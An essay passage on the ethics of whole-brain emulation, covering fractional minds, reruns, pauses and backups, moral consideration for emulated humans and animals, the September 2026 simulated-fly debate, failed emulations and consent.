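Unreliable hardware raises the question of whether a machine could contain a fraction of a mind. Suppose each logic gate gives the correct output 99% of the time, and on one lucky run they all do. Perfect gates would be running Ruth's program, and completely random gates would not, even if they happened to produce the right sequence. Bostrom sees no plausible cut-off between these extremes. He suggests that the amount of experience falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable, so a machine could contain, for example, 0.85 of a mind. Its headache would feel exactly like a whole mind's, but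 there would be less pain, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

He concedes that we could instead say it was indeterminate whether the program was running, which seems easier to accept. But if he is right about fractions, the amount of Ana's experience could have shrunk while the bus still looked bright red to her. She would never have been wrong about its colour, so Chalmers's argument against fading would be much weaker.

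Rerunning an emulation also duplicates its experience. Researchers who rerun a minute of Leo's life a thousand times, without changing anything, create a thousand minutes of experience. If he has a headache during that minute, the reruns add up to nearly 17 hours of pain, though Leo never remembers more than one minute of it.

Pausing an emulation seems less troubling. If experience depends on computation, Ruth has no experiences while the computer is idle, and she notices no gap when it starts again. She is much like a patient under general anaesthetic, provided that someone intends to restart her. It is hard to see how a permanent pause would differ from death.

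Restoring a backup is harder to judge. Suppose Ruth's computer burns down on Friday and her employer restores Monday's copy. On a psychological view of identity, this resembles four days of amnesia. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that some supporters of emulation regard every branch as a new person from the moment it splits off, so that ending it is death. If so, an employer who starts each day with the same well-rested copy of Ruth ends someone's life every evening. Calling the end of a branch death seems too strong if the branch lasts an hour, because patients sometimes forget the hour before an operation and nobody thinks they have died. It seems much more reasonable if the branch has lasted ten years and has friends of its own. Parfit's kind of survival can account for the difference because it comes in degrees.

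### What would people owe an emulation?

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. It argues that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, and so would deserve similar consideration. An emulated Ruth is a natural example. She makes plans, cares about her sister and objects to being switched off, as the original would. A biological naturalist can reply that she feels nothing, which would be a relevant difference. But someone who is only fairly sure of this would take a serious moral risk by treating her as a mere tool.

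The Reducing Suffering essay *Which Computations Do I Care About?* suggests that if you woke up after a copying procedure and couldn't tell from the inside whether you were the original or the copy, both should have equal moral weight. This assumes that the copy has experiences. If it has none, anyone who consciously wonders which one she is must be the original.

The first whole-brain emulations will probably be of animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for them, under which people should treat an emulated animal as they ought to treat the real one. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, he suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it copies. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the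 simulated tail".

That example has some force even if the emulated mouse feels nothing. In a passage quoted by Inverse, Sandberg describes theories on which we have no duties to animals themselves, only "indirect duties towards humanity" in how we treat them. Someone who enjoys hurting a realistic mouse may become crueller to other people. But this concern applies equally to a convincing cartoon mouse, so it can't be the main reason for protecting emulations.

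One objection to the principle is that, if emulations can't suffer, it could hold back experiments that would have spared real animals. This drawback is fairly small, because the principle would still permit any experiment that is acceptable on a live mouse. The principle also gives emulations no more protection than we already give animals, which for a fly is very little. A harder problem is deciding what a partial model is analogous to. A model with all of a mouse's neurons but no hormones isn't a mouse, and its distress, if it has any, might be unlike anything a mouse could feel.

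The simulated flies of September 2026 raised this question in public. After programmers showed the fly connectome playing video games, others presented a virtual fly as a cryptocurrency trader, and a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing it. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because philosophers disagree even about real flies. In the PhilPapers survey, 35% accepted that some are conscious and 38% rejected it. Still, a model that can't get hungry or learn from what happens to it gives us little reason to worry. Better models could give us more reason, and amateurs may well run them at home, where no ethics committee will review their work.

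### The failed attempts

Builders of a human emulation would almost certainly produce many flawed ones first. One might be in constant pain because of a wrongly set ion channel and be unable to say so. A passage quoted by Gizmodo compares early conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities. The machines would suffer from their defects and have "no representatives in any ethics committee".

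The principle of analogy gives these emulations too little protection, because it bases their treatment on the healthy original. Engineers could reduce the danger by testing each part separately, running the whole brain only briefly, and blocking simulated pain signals until they understood the results. They would also have to decide what to do with a damaged emulation. Deleting it might kill someone, and leaving it running might prolong its suffering. Saving its state and pausing it would at least allow somebody to repair it later.

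An emulation would also raise questions about consent. If Ruth agreed to the scan, her emulation would remember agreeing. On a psychological view of identity, this was the emulation's own decision, but on a biological view, Ruth agreed on behalf of someone else. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, but an emulation that left the project would still need somebody to pay for a computer to run it, perhaps at $40,000 an hour. If Schons is right that the first human emulations will combine data from many people, they would have no single original who could have agreed for them.

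Even a successful emulation might not have a good life. In the McGovern Institute piece, the neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff asks what would give an emulation satisfaction or a sense of purpose, and how it could escape virtual equivalents of suffering and death. Lienkaemper wouldn't want such a life, because "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". She calls it impractical and selfish to spend effort on digital immortality instead of on the Earth's ecosystems.

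Others at the institute see more reason to go on. Brown thinks that serious work on emulation would force neuroscientists to face some of their hardest problems. Ila Fiete, who believes it may be possible to transfer consciousness, says that people can't be stopped from pursuing an idea once they have it, but hopes they can build guardrails. Caviola and Saad asked experts whether it would be good to ban the creation of any conscious computer system until 2040, and found them divided but slightly in favour. Such a ban would delay human emulation little if Schons's date of the late 2040s is right. But it would have to allow work on worms and flies, or specify how much of an animal a model may copy before it counts as a mind.
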